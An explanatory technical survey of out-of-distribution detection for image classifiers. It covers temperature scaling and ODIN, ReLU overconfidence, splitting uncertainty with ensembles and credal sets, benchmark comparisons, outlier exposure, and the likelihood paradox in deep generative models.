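At low temperatures, confidence depends mostly on the gap between the two largest logits, which is 2 for A and 3 for B. At high temperatures, it depends on the gap between the largest logit and the average logit, which is 4 for A and 2 for B. Changing the temperature T can help or hurt detection, because T is fitted without OOD images.

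ODIN makes deliberate use of this by choosing T for detection instead of calibration. It also alters the image before scoring it:

$$\tilde x=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x\log\max_k p_k(x;T)\bigr).$$

ODIN's preprocessing step changes every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the classifier's confidence. The score is the maximum softmax probability of the altered image. Liang and colleagues added this step because they observed that confidence tends to rise more for in-distribution images than for out-of-distribution images, which widens the gap between their scores.

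### Networks that grow more confident far from the data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a large family of classifiers gives high-confidence predictions on inputs far from the training data, where this approach needs low confidence. These classifiers are networks built from linear layers and ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero.

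For any given input, each ReLU either passes its value on or outputs zero. Inputs with the same on-off pattern form a convex region with flat sides, and within that region the whole network reduces to a linear formula, z(x) = Vx + a. The number of regions is finite. Now multiply an input x by a growing number α, which moves it outwards along a straight line. A straight line that leaves a convex region never comes back, so from some point on the input stays in a single region. The lead of class k over class j there is

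$$z_k(\alpha x)-z_j(\alpha x)=\alpha\,(v_k-v_j)^{\top}x+(a_k-a_j),$$

where v_k is the row of V for class k. If no two rows are identical, then in almost every direction one class has the largest value of vᵀx. Its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α, so its probability approaches 1. If the lead is 2α − 1, for instance, two-class confidence is 73% at α = 1 and 99.3% at α = 3. At α = 10 it is within one part in 100 million of certainty.

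A higher temperature only slows this growth, so rescaling the softmax cannot prevent it. The softmax itself is not the cause, however. Hein and colleagues also showed that radial basis function networks, whose logits are weighted sums of Gaussian bumps centred on the training inputs, give nearly equal probabilities far from the data. All the bumps fade there, so the logits approach zero.

The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have an upper limit. Moving an X-ray outwards makes it brighter, and its pixels soon reach white. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't explain why a classifier is confident about a new pneumonia, whose X-rays lie close to the training data.

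Hein and colleagues' remedy was to train the classifier to be unsure about noise images, including versions slightly altered to raise its confidence. This also reduced its confidence on unrelated photographs. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a class whose logit exceeds the others far from the data, and proves that confidence in the known classes can't become arbitrarily high there.

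### Separating ambiguity from disagreement

Even when a classifier is suitably unsure, its uncertainty can have two causes. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz give the example of a classifier for cows and camels, which may be unsure because a photograph of one of these animals is too blurred to tell which it is, or because the photograph shows a screwdriver. A single set of label probabilities can't distinguish these cases, but the predictions of several models can.

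Suppose M plausible models give label probabilities p⁽¹⁾, …, p⁽ᴹ⁾ for an input, with average p̄. Let H(p) = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k be the entropy, which measures in bits how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Then

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m H(p^{(m)})}_{\text{expected entropy}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p^{(m)}\,\|\,\bar p\bigr)}_{\text{mutual information}}.$$

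This follows from writing each divergence as Σ p⁽ᵐ⁾ log₂ p⁽ᵐ⁾ − Σ p⁽ᵐ⁾ log₂ p̄ and averaging over the models. The first term becomes minus the expected entropy, and the second becomes the entropy of p̄. Expected entropy is the average uncertainty within each model, so it measures ambiguity, or aleatoric uncertainty. Mutual information measures how much the models disagree, so it estimates epistemic uncertainty. It is zero only if all the models give the same probabilities.

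Here is how two models might judge three X-rays when there are two conditions:

| X-ray | Model 1 | Model 2 | Total | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear case | 90%, 10% | 90%, 10% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Ambiguous case | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar case | 90%, 10% | 10%, 90% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The average probabilities are 50% and 50% in both the ambiguous and the unfamiliar case, so the maximum softmax probability of the average is the same for both. Mutual information differs between the two cases, and a detector can use its negative as the score. This score fails if all the models confidently choose the same wrong condition.

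### Where the different models come from

In Bayesian statistics, the models have weights θ drawn from the posterior distribution, which gives the plausibility of every possible θ after seeing the training data D. The prediction averages over all of them:

$$p(y\mid x)=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta.$$

Nobody can compute this integral for a realistic network, so practical methods approximate it with a sample of models.

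**Monte Carlo dropout** gets its sample of predictions from one trained network. Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, usually to reduce overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on at test time and runs the same image through the network many times, dropping different activations each time. In *probly*, a software package and comparison of uncertainty methods, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) use 100 runs per image and drop half of the activations.

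**Deep ensembles** train several copies of the network from different random starting weights, so that their predictions can differ where the training data don't determine the answer. *probly* uses ten copies, which take about ten times as much computation to train and run as a single network.

Hein and colleagues' theorem applies to every member of a ReLU ensemble. Far enough from the data, each member predicts some label with near certainty, so the expected entropy approaches zero. Mutual information is high if the members predict different labels and close to zero if they all predict the same one, but the theorem doesn't determine which happens.

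### Uncertainty from a single network

Evidential networks are designed to avoid the computation needed to train and run many models. A single network outputs a parameter α_k for each of the K classes, and these parameters define a Dirichlet distribution over label probabilities. The predicted probability of class k is α_k/Σα, and the epistemic uncertainty, called vacuity, is K/Σα.

With three conditions, the parameters (2, 2, 2) and (20, 20, 20) both give each condition a probability of one third, but the vacuity is 0.5 for the first and 0.05 for the second. The first could describe an unfamiliar X-ray and the second an ambiguous one that resembles plenty of training data.

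Methods differ in how they learn these parameters. Standard evidential networks set α_k = exp(z_k) + 1 and train on ordinary labelled images, with a penalty that discourages large parameters where the labels do not support them. Their weakness is that each training image usually has just one label, which indicates the right answer but not how much evidence there is for it. Prior networks train on outliers as well as labelled images, and learn to output a flat Dirichlet for the outliers. Posterior networks estimate the density of the features within each class and multiply it by the number of training images in the class, so an X-ray far from every class should get little evidence.

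The Spectral-Normalized Gaussian Process (SNGP) instead makes uncertainty depend on distance. Its final layer approximates a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows as features move away from the training features. This helps only if unfamiliar images also have distant features. Many image networks consist of residual blocks, which compute x + g(x). If g multiplies distances by at most L, and L is below 1, then

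$$(1-L)\,\|x-x'\|\le\|(x+g(x))-(x'+g(x'))\|\le(1+L)\,\|x-x'\|,$$

so the block can't map two different inputs to the same point. Spectral normalization keeps L down by limiting how much each layer can stretch its input. In *probly* the limit is 6, which is too loose to guarantee the lower bound.

### Credal sets

A credal set is a set of label distributions that are all plausible for an input. One way to build it is to take the lowest and highest probability that an ensemble's members give each class, and include every distribution within those limits. The epistemic uncertainty is the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest.

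For the unfamiliar X-ray in the table, each condition's probability ranges from 10% to 90%, so the entropies range from 0.47 to 1. The credal measure is the difference, 0.53, which here equals the mutual information. If nine out of ten models gave 90% and 10% and the tenth gave the reverse, mutual information would fall to 0.21, but the credal measure would stay at 0.53. One model with a different prediction is enough to raise the credal measure. This helps if an unfamiliar image changes the predictions of only a few models, but it also makes the measure sensitive to a single bad model.

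Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, build credal sets from a single trained model. For each class, they add a constant t to its logit on every training image and find the range of t that keeps the likelihood of the training labels above a chosen fraction of its original value. For a new image, a class with probability p then gets every probability of the form

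$$\frac{p\,e^{t}}{p\,e^{t}+1-p}$$

with t in that range. The range is the same for all images, so the interval depends only on p. Two images with the same softmax output get the same credal set, however unfamiliar one of them is.

A newer method from an overlapping group fixes this by looking at the training images near the new one. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, compare the new image's features with those of every training image and add up the similarities to get an amount of evidence, e(x). The credal set contains every distribution p with

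$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,p)\le\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{e(x)},$$

where p̂ holds the similarity-weighted label frequencies and α is a plausibility threshold. With α = 0.5, the limit is 0.007 if the evidence is 100 and 0.69 if it is 1. The set therefore widens where similar training images are scarce. Apart from a constant factor, e(x) is a kernel density estimate of the features, so the method brings back a model of the inputs.

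### How the methods compare on ImageNet

*probly*, from November 2026, has the most up-to-date comparison. Hofman and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it with each method. The near OOD sets were SSB-hard, whose classes closely resemble ImageNet's, and NINCO. The far OOD sets were photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist and close-ups of textures. Each method used the measure of epistemic uncertainty that its inventors proposed, where they had proposed one. The AUROCs are averages over three runs:

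| Method | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Single classifier | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Single classifier, temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Deep ensemble, mutual information | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Same ensemble, credal set | 0.800 | 0.828 |
| Credal relative likelihood | 0.806 | 0.827 |
| SNGP | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| Evidential network | 0.735 | 0.743 |
| Posterior network | 0.547 | 0.564 |
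| Credal set from a single model | 0.644 | 0.678 |

Credal relative likelihood, the best method on near OOD images, also trains ten networks but deliberately pushes them towards different predictions. It beats the single classifier by only 0.029 on these images, and in about a fifth of pairs the OOD image still scores as more familiar than the ID image. Running dropout 100 times per image brought almost no benefit. The two ensemble rows use the same ten trained networks, so the gain from 0.783 to 0.800 comes entirely from measuring their disagreement differently.

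The evidential network did worse than the single classifier, and the posterior network was barely better than chance. On CIFAR-10, their near-OOD AUROCs of 0.861 and 0.837 were closer to the single classifier's 0.872. But a later variant, the natural posterior network, got 0.256 there, which means it usually gave lower uncertainty scores to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. These results support earlier criticism that evidential methods don't measure epistemic uncertainty faithfully.

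The ImageNet figures may understate what ensembles can do, because all ten members started from the same pretrained weights and differed only through the randomness of fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, where the members were trained from scratch, the ensemble raised the near-OOD AUROC from 0.872 to 0.901, and the credal version raised it to 0.918.

The ensemble's AUROC also differed greatly between the two near OOD sets, which the averages don't show. It was 0.717 on SSB-hard but 0.849 on NINCO, higher than on either far OOD set.

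A single classifier compares much better with other methods at selective prediction, the task of withholding the predictions most likely to be wrong. Its accuracy on the remaining ImageNet images, averaged over all rejection rates, was 0.927, while the best method, the deep ensemble, got 0.935.

### The best measure depends on the task

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (December 2025) that no measure of uncertainty is best for everything. They generalise the entropy split to any suitable loss. Total uncertainty is the expected loss of the models' average prediction, aleatoric uncertainty is the loss that would remain if one knew the true label probabilities, and epistemic uncertainty is the difference. The logarithmic loss gives the entropy split. With the Brier loss, epistemic uncertainty is the average squared distance between each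 model's probabilities and the average probabilities. With the zero-one loss, which counts wrong labels, it is zero whenever all the models favour the same label.

Mutual information was the best measure for OOD detection in every test of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, across three ways of sampling models. With an ensemble of five and house numbers as the OOD images, the AUROC was 0.872 for mutual information, 0.868 for the Brier version and 0.776 for the zero-one version. The zero-one measure is zero if one model gives two classes probabilities of 90% and 10% and another gives them 60% and 40%, because both models favour the same class. Yet their disagreement about how clear the case is may be a sign that the image is unfamiliar. The same weakness appeared on ImageNet in the *probly* comparison, where switching SNGP from mutual information to the zero-one measure reduced its AUROC on NINCO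 from 0.822 to 0.520.

Selective prediction, by contrast, aims to avoid wrong labels, so the best images to reject are those with the highest expected error rate. This rate is one minus the largest average class probability, and it equals total uncertainty under the zero-one loss. In a test with a random forest that predicted forest cover types, ranking by this quantity gave an average error of 0.204 over all rejection rates, compared with 0.234 for total entropy. A hospital that wants to catch both likely misdiagnoses and new diseases would therefore do best to compute two scores from the same ensemble, one for each purpose.

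They also tested active learning, in which a model picks images for people to label next, and the zero-one version of epistemic uncertainty did best. This result has held up less well, since in the *probly* comparison choosing images by total uncertainty generally worked at least as well as using epistemic uncertainty.

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier are also cautious about their detection result, because an AUROC reflects the kind of shift in the test as well as the quality of the measure. They cite Li and colleagues' objection that such scores answer the wrong question. Mutual information may lead partly because of the kinds of unfamiliar image in these benchmarks.

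## Whether the objectives are really different

Methods that learn a density, a boundary or a classifier's uncertainty can be equivalent as detectors, because a detector uses its score only to rank inputs and different formulas can produce the same ranking. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out which methods would rank inputs the same way if each found the best possible solution to its own training objective.

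### When two scores are equivalent

They call two scores equivalent if both have the same AUROC for every pair of ID and OOD distributions. They prove that this happens exactly when one score is a strictly increasing function of the other.

Applying an increasing function to a score keeps images in the same order, so it doesn't change the AUROC, which depends only on that order. Conversely, suppose the ID distribution always produces one particular image and the OOD distribution always produces another. The AUROC is then 0.5 if the two images score the same, and otherwise 1 or 0 depending on which scores higher. Two scores with the same AUROC on every such pair must therefore put all images in the same order. This means equivalent scores also have the same FPR@95.

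### Density as a classifier against noise

Suppose a network learns to tell ID images, with density p(x), from OOD images, with density q(x), and sees λ OOD images for every ID image. The share of ID images among those that look like x is

$$p(\text{in}\mid x)=\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+\lambda\,q(x)}.$$

If the network outputs f as its probability that x is ID, its expected cross-entropy loss at x is

$$-p(\text{in}\mid x)\log f-\bigl(1-p(\text{in}\mid x)\bigr)\log(1-f),$$

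which is smallest at f = p(in|x). The optimal classifier therefore outputs p(in|x) everywhere. Writing r for the likelihood ratio p(x)/q(x) and dividing through by q(x) gives

$$p(\text{in}\mid x)=\frac{r}{r+\lambda}.$$

This increases with r for any λ, so a likelihood ratio ranks inputs in the same order as the optimal classifier between its two distributions. Some detectors compute such a ratio from two generative models to correct the problems of using only one. In principle, a single two-class classifier could replace both models.

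If the OOD images are uniform noise, with every pixel drawn at random between 0 and 1, then q(x) = 1 everywhere and p(in|x) = p(x)/(p(x) + λ). The true density is therefore equivalent to the optimal classifier between training images and noise.

This restates Bishop's even-spread assumption in a form that is easier to judge. Training a network to tell chest X-rays from static would be a poor way to build a detector for a new pneumonia. Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that a network trained to tell images from noise can't be expected to provide much useful information about other natural images, and that this helps explain why density does poorly on them.

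The argument is persuasive about the target, but it partly relies on intuitions about real classifiers. If one photograph has a density of 10^1000 and another 10^2000, the ideal classifier ranks them correctly, but the probabilities it assigns them are both within about 10^−1000 of one. Getting the order wrong would therefore barely change a real classifier's training loss. It would change the maximum-likelihood loss much more, because that loss uses log-densities, which here differ by a factor of two. So a density model could still learn useful differences between photographs that a noise classifier would miss.

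In Bitterwolf and colleagues' own test, neither approach learned much that was useful. They trained two density models and a noise classifier on CIFAR-10 and measured the AUROC:

| Score | Uniform noise | House numbers | Classrooms | Average of seven sets without uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density, autoregressive model | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Density, variational autoencoder | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
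| Classifier against noise | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.46 |

All three methods distinguish photographs from static perfectly, but their results differ on almost everything else. The noise classifier's loss fell almost to zero within the first few passes through the data, leaving little signal for further training.

Even a perfectly estimated density can be the wrong score for OOD detection. Li and colleagues give an example in which ID inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD inputs one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An input of −3 has a low ID density, yet it is far more likely to be ID than OOD. The ratio of ID to OOD likelihood falls as x rises, so the best score is −x, which has an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.86 for the true ID density. A Gaussian model with its mean far too low would fit the ID data badly but rank inputs almost as well as −x.

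### One quantity with different stand-ins for q

Several of the objectives described so far now look like estimates of the same quantity, p(in|x), with different images standing in for the unknown outliers:

| Method | What stands in for unfamiliar images |
|---|---|
| Density; one-class boundaries | Inputs spread evenly over the space |
| Likelihood ratio | The training data of the second model, such as randomly altered ID images |
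| Relative Mahalanobis distance | Features drawn from the background Gaussian |
| Learning from an unlabelled batch | This week's undiagnosed X-rays |
| Training with known outliers | A large collection of other photographs |

The softmax confidence of an ordinary classifier measures how probable the top label is if the image is ID. This is a different quantity from the one in this table, so it doesn't belong here. Methods that use both labels and known outliers combine the two quantities in different ways.

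### Three ways to train with known outliers

**Outlier exposure** keeps the K known classes and trains the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on outliers. ID images have their usual labels, while each outlier has a uniform label that gives every class a probability of 1/K. The score is the largest softmax probability.

**A background class** is an extra output, number K + 1, whose training examples are the outliers. The score can be either one minus the probability of that class or the largest probability among the K known classes.

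**Energy fine-tuning** uses the size of the logits, which the softmax function discards. The energy of an image is

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{z_k(x)},$$

so large logits mean low energy. Besides the usual classification loss, the network pays a penalty if an ID image has an energy above a limit E_in or an outlier has one below a higher limit E_out. The score is −E(x).

### The scores they are really estimating

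The ideal solution for each method depends only on m, the largest class probability for an image x given that it is ID, and p(in|x), the probability that x is ID rather than from the outlier distribution used in training.

The background class is the simplest case. The ideal network gives class K + 1 a probability of 1 − p(in|x) and shares out the rest among the known classes. Its two possible scores are therefore

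$$s_1=p(\text{in}\mid x),\qquad s_2=p(\text{in}\mid x)\,m.$$

For energy fine-tuning, the expected penalty at x, for an energy between the two limits, is

$$p(\text{in}\mid x)\,(E-E_{\text{in}})^2+\bigl(1-p(\text{in}\mid x)\bigr)(E_{\text{out}}-E)^2.$$

The energy loss is lowest when E equals the weighted average of the limits, p(in|x)·E_in + (1 − p(in|x))·E_out. Since E_in is the lower limit, −E increases linearly with p(in|x), so it is equivalent to s₁. The classification loss doesn't change this, because adding the same number to every logit changes the energy but not the label probabilities.

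Under outlier exposure, an image that could be either ID or an outlier has a mixture of two targets. The ideal output for class k is

$$p(\text{in}\mid x)\,P(k\mid x,\text{in})+\bigl(1-p(\text{in}\mid x)\bigr)\frac1K,$$

and its largest value is

$$s_3=p(\text{in}\mid x)\Bigl(m-\frac1K\Bigr)+\frac1K.$$

A small example with ten classes shows that these scores are not equivalent:

| Image | Probability of being ID | m | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
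|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.540 | 0.580 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.8 | 0.544 | 0.564 |

Image B is more likely than image A to be ID, but its label is less clear. Scores s₁ and s₂ rank B as more in-distribution, while s₃ ranks A higher because subtracting 1/K gives the classifier's confidence more weight.

If the outliers encountered in use resemble those in training, s₁ is optimal and the other two scores only add error. Otherwise, p(in|x) can be misleading, and the classifier's confidence may help detect some outliers that p(in|x) misses. The difference between s₃ and s₂ is (1 − p(in|x))/K, so it shrinks as the number of classes grows. With 100 classes instead of ten, s₃ would also rank B first, by 0.546 to 0.544.

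The score s₃ fails completely in one situation. Bitterwolf and colleagues imagine a classifier that names the country that issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin has a national design and the other is the same everywhere. Half the training photographs show the common side, for which the best answer is a uniform distribution over countries. If the training outliers are poker chips, outlier exposure trains the classifier to give the same answer for them. With ten countries, s₃ is 0.1 for both a chip and the common side of a coin. But s₁ is 0 for the chip and 1 for the coin, and s₂ is 0 for the chip and 0.1 for the coin, so both can separate them. A hospital has the same problem if some ordinary X-rays are too ambiguous to support any diagnosis.

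Delić, Grcić and Šegvić (2024), in *Outlier detection by ensembling uncertainty with negative objectness*, make a related complaint that training for low confidence conflates uncertainty with recognising outliers. Their outlier score is the probability of a background class minus the largest known-class probability. Ideally, this equals (1 − s₁) − s₂, so it ranks images by s₁ + s₂, or p(in|x)(1 + m). This ranking depends more on p(in|x) than s₂ does, and it can also separate the coins from the chips.

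### What happened on CIFAR in 2022

The equivalences hold for ideal solutions. Real networks have limited data and may converge very slowly, and their architecture favours some solutions over others. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore trained the methods with the same architecture and the same outliers, about nine million photographs from the OpenImages dataset. (Energy fine-tuning started from a classifier that had already finished training.) None of the test sets served as training outliers. The figures are FPR@95:

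| Method | CIFAR-10 classifier, average | Same, CIFAR-100 images | CIFAR-100 classifier, average | Same, CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax confidence | 53.0% | 60.4% | 67.6% | 80.6% |
| Energy fine-tuning (s₁) | 18.6% | 65.6% | 35.9% | 92.8% |
| Background class (s₁) | 18.8% | 72.0% | 31.1% | 93.9% |
| Background class (s₂) | 16.5% | 55.2% | 33.3% | 84.5% |
| Outlier exposure (s₃) | 15.2% | 54.1% | 35.0% | 84.6% |

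The choice of score mattered a good deal on near OOD images. The two background-class rows come from the same trained network, yet s₁ accepted 72.0% of CIFAR-100 images and s₂ only 55.2%. On near OOD images, s₁ was also worse than an ordinary classifier trained without outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues emphasize the averages, which show that training with outliers improved all the methods a lot and that the methods differed little. But the averages include two kinds of noise and a set of classroom photographs, on which the error fell almost to zero.

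The experiments also show that performance depends on how a network estimates p(in|x). A separate two-class network, trained only to tell CIFAR-10 from OpenImages, had an average FPR@95 of 23.5%. When it shared all but its last layer with the classifier, this fell to 19.6%. The objective was the same, but learning the labels as well gave the network better features, a practical advantage that the analysis of ideal solutions can't show.

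### How far known outliers stand in for unknown ones

The choice of outliers mattered more than the choice of method. With 80 Million Tiny Images as the source, outlier exposure accepted only 26.1% of CIFAR-100 images as CIFAR-10, compared with 54.1% when it used OpenImages. The training settings differed slightly, but there is a more obvious explanation. Both CIFAR datasets were originally selected from Tiny Images, so those outliers closely resembled the test images. (The creators of Tiny Images have since withdrawn it because it contained offensive pictures.)

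With house numbers as the training outliers, the shared two-class network rejected every house number in the test, but it accepted an average of 73% of other unfamiliar images, and all of the uniform noise. Multiplying by the classifier's confidence, which turns s₁ into s₂, cut the average to 46%. Bitterwolf and colleagues also warn that ID images and outliers must not differ in some trivial way, such as the method used to shrink them. Otherwise the network learns to recognise the resizing method and gets a perfect training score, but fails to detect unfamiliar images.

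Similar problems can arise without an obvious mistake. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that outliers from another dataset make a detector overfit to the differences between datasets. A striking example appears in the detailed results of Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*. They trained outlier exposure on CIFAR-100, with outliers from 597 classes of Tiny ImageNet, and tested it on two near OOD sets. One was other classes from Tiny ImageNet and the other was CIFAR-10:

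| Method | FPR@95, other Tiny ImageNet classes | FPR@95, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| VOS, which generates artificial outliers | 51.9% | 59.2% |
| Outlier exposure | 0.2% | 61.3% |

Outlier exposure's average of 30.7% on near OOD images reflects a large improvement only on images from the same collection as the training outliers, where its result was nearly perfect. It brought no improvement on the others. The two parts of Tiny ImageNet had no classes in common, so the network had probably learned to recognise the collection.

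Li and colleagues tested how outlier exposure affects the classifier itself. They trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with the same kind of Tiny ImageNet outliers. Outlier exposure improved detection on most datasets with new classes, though not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers. But it reduced accuracy by over 10% on images of familiar classes that looked different from the training images. These included images from other collections and CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise.

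For a hospital, this could mean more wrong diagnoses after it buys a new scanner. Li and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy to training the network to be unsure about a large and varied set of images. Accuracy depends only on which label the network ranks first, so lower confidence alone can't explain the fall. The training must also have changed which features the network relies on. Li and colleagues also report a significant loss of accuracy on ordinary test images, but other studies find this less consistently. Bitterwolf and colleagues found almost no loss on CIFAR-10 (95.1% against 95.2%), and Wan and colleagues found a loss of about half a percentage point.

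Li and colleagues' earlier experiment, with cups and skyscrapers as the background class, shows that narrow outliers don't generalise, but using only two classes of outliers is a very weak version of the method. A background class did far better with more varied outliers in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026). The known classes were four diseases of apple leaves plus healthy leaves, and the outliers were 1,600 assorted photographs. On pictures of flowers, which were not knowingly included in the training outliers, the AUROC was 0.415 for ordinary softmax confidence, 0.826 for outlier exposure, 0.952 for energy fine-tuning and 0.999 for the background class.

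These results don't contradict Li and colleagues as much as they seem to. The known images were all close-ups of apple leaves, so almost any other photograph differs from them in the same obvious ways. Shah didn't test an unfamiliar leaf disease, which would be the equivalent of the new pneumonia. The background-class network also started from general ImageNet weights, while the other two methods fine-tuned a finished leaf classifier. That may be why the background class beat energy fine-tuning, although their ideal scores are equivalent.

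### Outlier labels that keep some class information

Wan and colleagues accept training on known outliers but object to giving them uniform labels. A school bus looks more like a truck than a cat, and a uniform label trains the network to ignore that. They call this over-softening, and argue that reducing the differences between classes too much leaves ID images and outliers less well separated.

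Their method, AOE, derives each outlier's label from the network's own prediction, softened by a temperature T that the network learns during training. Suppose a classifier of trucks, dogs and cats gives a school bus logits of 4, 1 and 0:

| Label for the school bus | Truck | Dog | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current prediction | 94% | 5% | 2% |
| Adaptive label, T = 2 | 74% | 16% | 10% |
| Uniform label | 33% | 33% | 33% |

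The adaptive label still lowers the network's confidence, but it keeps truck in first place. On the OpenOOD benchmark, the FPR@95 changed as follows:

| Known classes | Near OOD, uniform labels | Near OOD, adaptive | Far OOD, uniform labels | Far OOD, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8% | 17.4% | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.7% | 30.1% | 54.8% | 46.1% |
| ImageNet-200 | 52.6% | 50.8% | 35.2% | 33.1% |

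The gains are consistent but mostly small, and the largest one comes mainly from house numbers. Part of that gain may not come from class information at all, since random soft labels lowered the far OOD figure on CIFAR-100 from 54.8% to 50.2%. Adaptive labels did little to reduce the dependence on Tiny ImageNet. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, the network still accepted 59.9% of CIFAR-10 images.

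Adaptive labels change the ideal solution less than they appear to. As long as T stays above 1, each round of softening flattens the prediction further until it is uniform. A network trained for long enough would therefore give a clear outlier the same output as under ordinary outlier exposure. The benefit must come from the way training approaches that output, or from stopping before it gets there. Wan and colleagues note that when the outliers have little in common with the known classes, the labels approach uniform ones and the advantage shrinks.

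They also leave Li and colleagues' main objection unanswered, because they did not report accuracy on familiar classes under covariate shift. On ordinary test images, accuracy was slightly higher with adaptive labels than with uniform ones, for example 86.5% against 85.8% on ImageNet-200.

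## Why generative models can rate unfamiliar images as more likely

Bitterwolf and colleagues trained two density models on CIFAR-10, and both gave most images of house numbers a higher density than the photographs they had learned from. A detector that flags low-density images as unfamiliar would therefore have done much worse than guessing. Researchers call this the likelihood paradox, and they disagree about whether the problem is the models or the use of density as a score.

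Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues found the effect in several kinds of generative model (*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, 2018). They trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on one dataset and measured the density of test images from that dataset and from another. They reported the results in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p̂(x) divided by the number of pixel values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher density.

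| Glow trained on | Familiar test images | Unfamiliar test images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST, pictures of clothing | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

The difference of 1.075 bits is per pixel value, and each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the total difference is about 3,300 bits. The model therefore typically assigns an image of a house number about 10^994 times the density of a photograph.

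PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder gave the same result. Glow models trained on ImageNet or on celebrity faces also gave house numbers a higher density than the kind of images they were trained on. Averaging five Glow models made almost no difference, and stopping the training early would not have helped. Images of a single flat colour had the highest density, at 0.589 bits per dimension (fewer bits mean higher density). A Glow model trained on house numbers, however, gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower density than house numbers.

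Nalisnick and colleagues explained this by the variance of the pixels. House numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs have similar average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less around them. If both datasets have the same mean x₀, a second-order approximation gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log\hat p]-\mathbb{E}_p[\log\hat p]\approx\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}\bigl\{\nabla^2\log\hat p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_p)\bigr\},$$

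where Σ_p and Σ_q are the covariance matrices of the familiar and unfamiliar images. If the log-density curves downwards from x₀, less variance means a higher average. For a type of flow whose determinant is the same for every image, they showed that the measured variances alone make house numbers win, whatever the flow's weights. As a check, they moved all pixels towards mid-grey, and the density of both datasets rose.

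The approximation is crude, as they acknowledge. It also leaves open whether a perfect density model would rank the images the same way.

### Typical samples are not the densest points

In many dimensions, a distribution can almost never produce samples near the points where its density is highest. For a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance of a sample from the centre is a sum of 3,072 independent terms that average 1, so the distance is close to √3072, or about 55. Nearly all samples lie between 53 and 58 from the centre. Yet the density is proportional to exp(−‖x‖²/2), so it is e^1536 times higher at the centre than at a distance of √3072. Samples hardly ever fall near the centre because that region has so little volume.

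Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggested that house numbers are like points near the centre. A detector should then flag densities that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low. Their test takes a batch of M images and computes

$$\hat\epsilon=\left|\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log\hat p(x_m)-H\right|,$$

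where H is the model's entropy, the average of −log p̂(x) over its own samples. In practice they got better results by averaging over the training images instead. To set the threshold, they drew many batches of size M from held-out familiar images and took the value that 99% of those batches stayed below.

| Model and training data | Unfamiliar images | Flagged, M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
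| Glow, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | Letters | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | Letters | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The test flagged at most 5% of familiar batches. It works well on large batches of house numbers, but each unfamiliar batch contained only images from the unfamiliar dataset. A hospital would see a few cases of a new disease mixed in with many ordinary X-rays, and averaging would dilute their effect.

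The test fails completely when the two sets of images have the same average log-density. A PixelCNN trained on clothing gave letters and clothing almost identical distributions of density, although with a variational autoencoder trained on the same clothing, the test flagged 99% of letter batches at M = 2. With a Glow model trained on faces, CIFAR images came closer to the expected value than held-out faces did. With a CIFAR-10 model, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even at M = 150. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute this to CIFAR-10 being a subset of CIFAR-100, but the two datasets have no classes in common.

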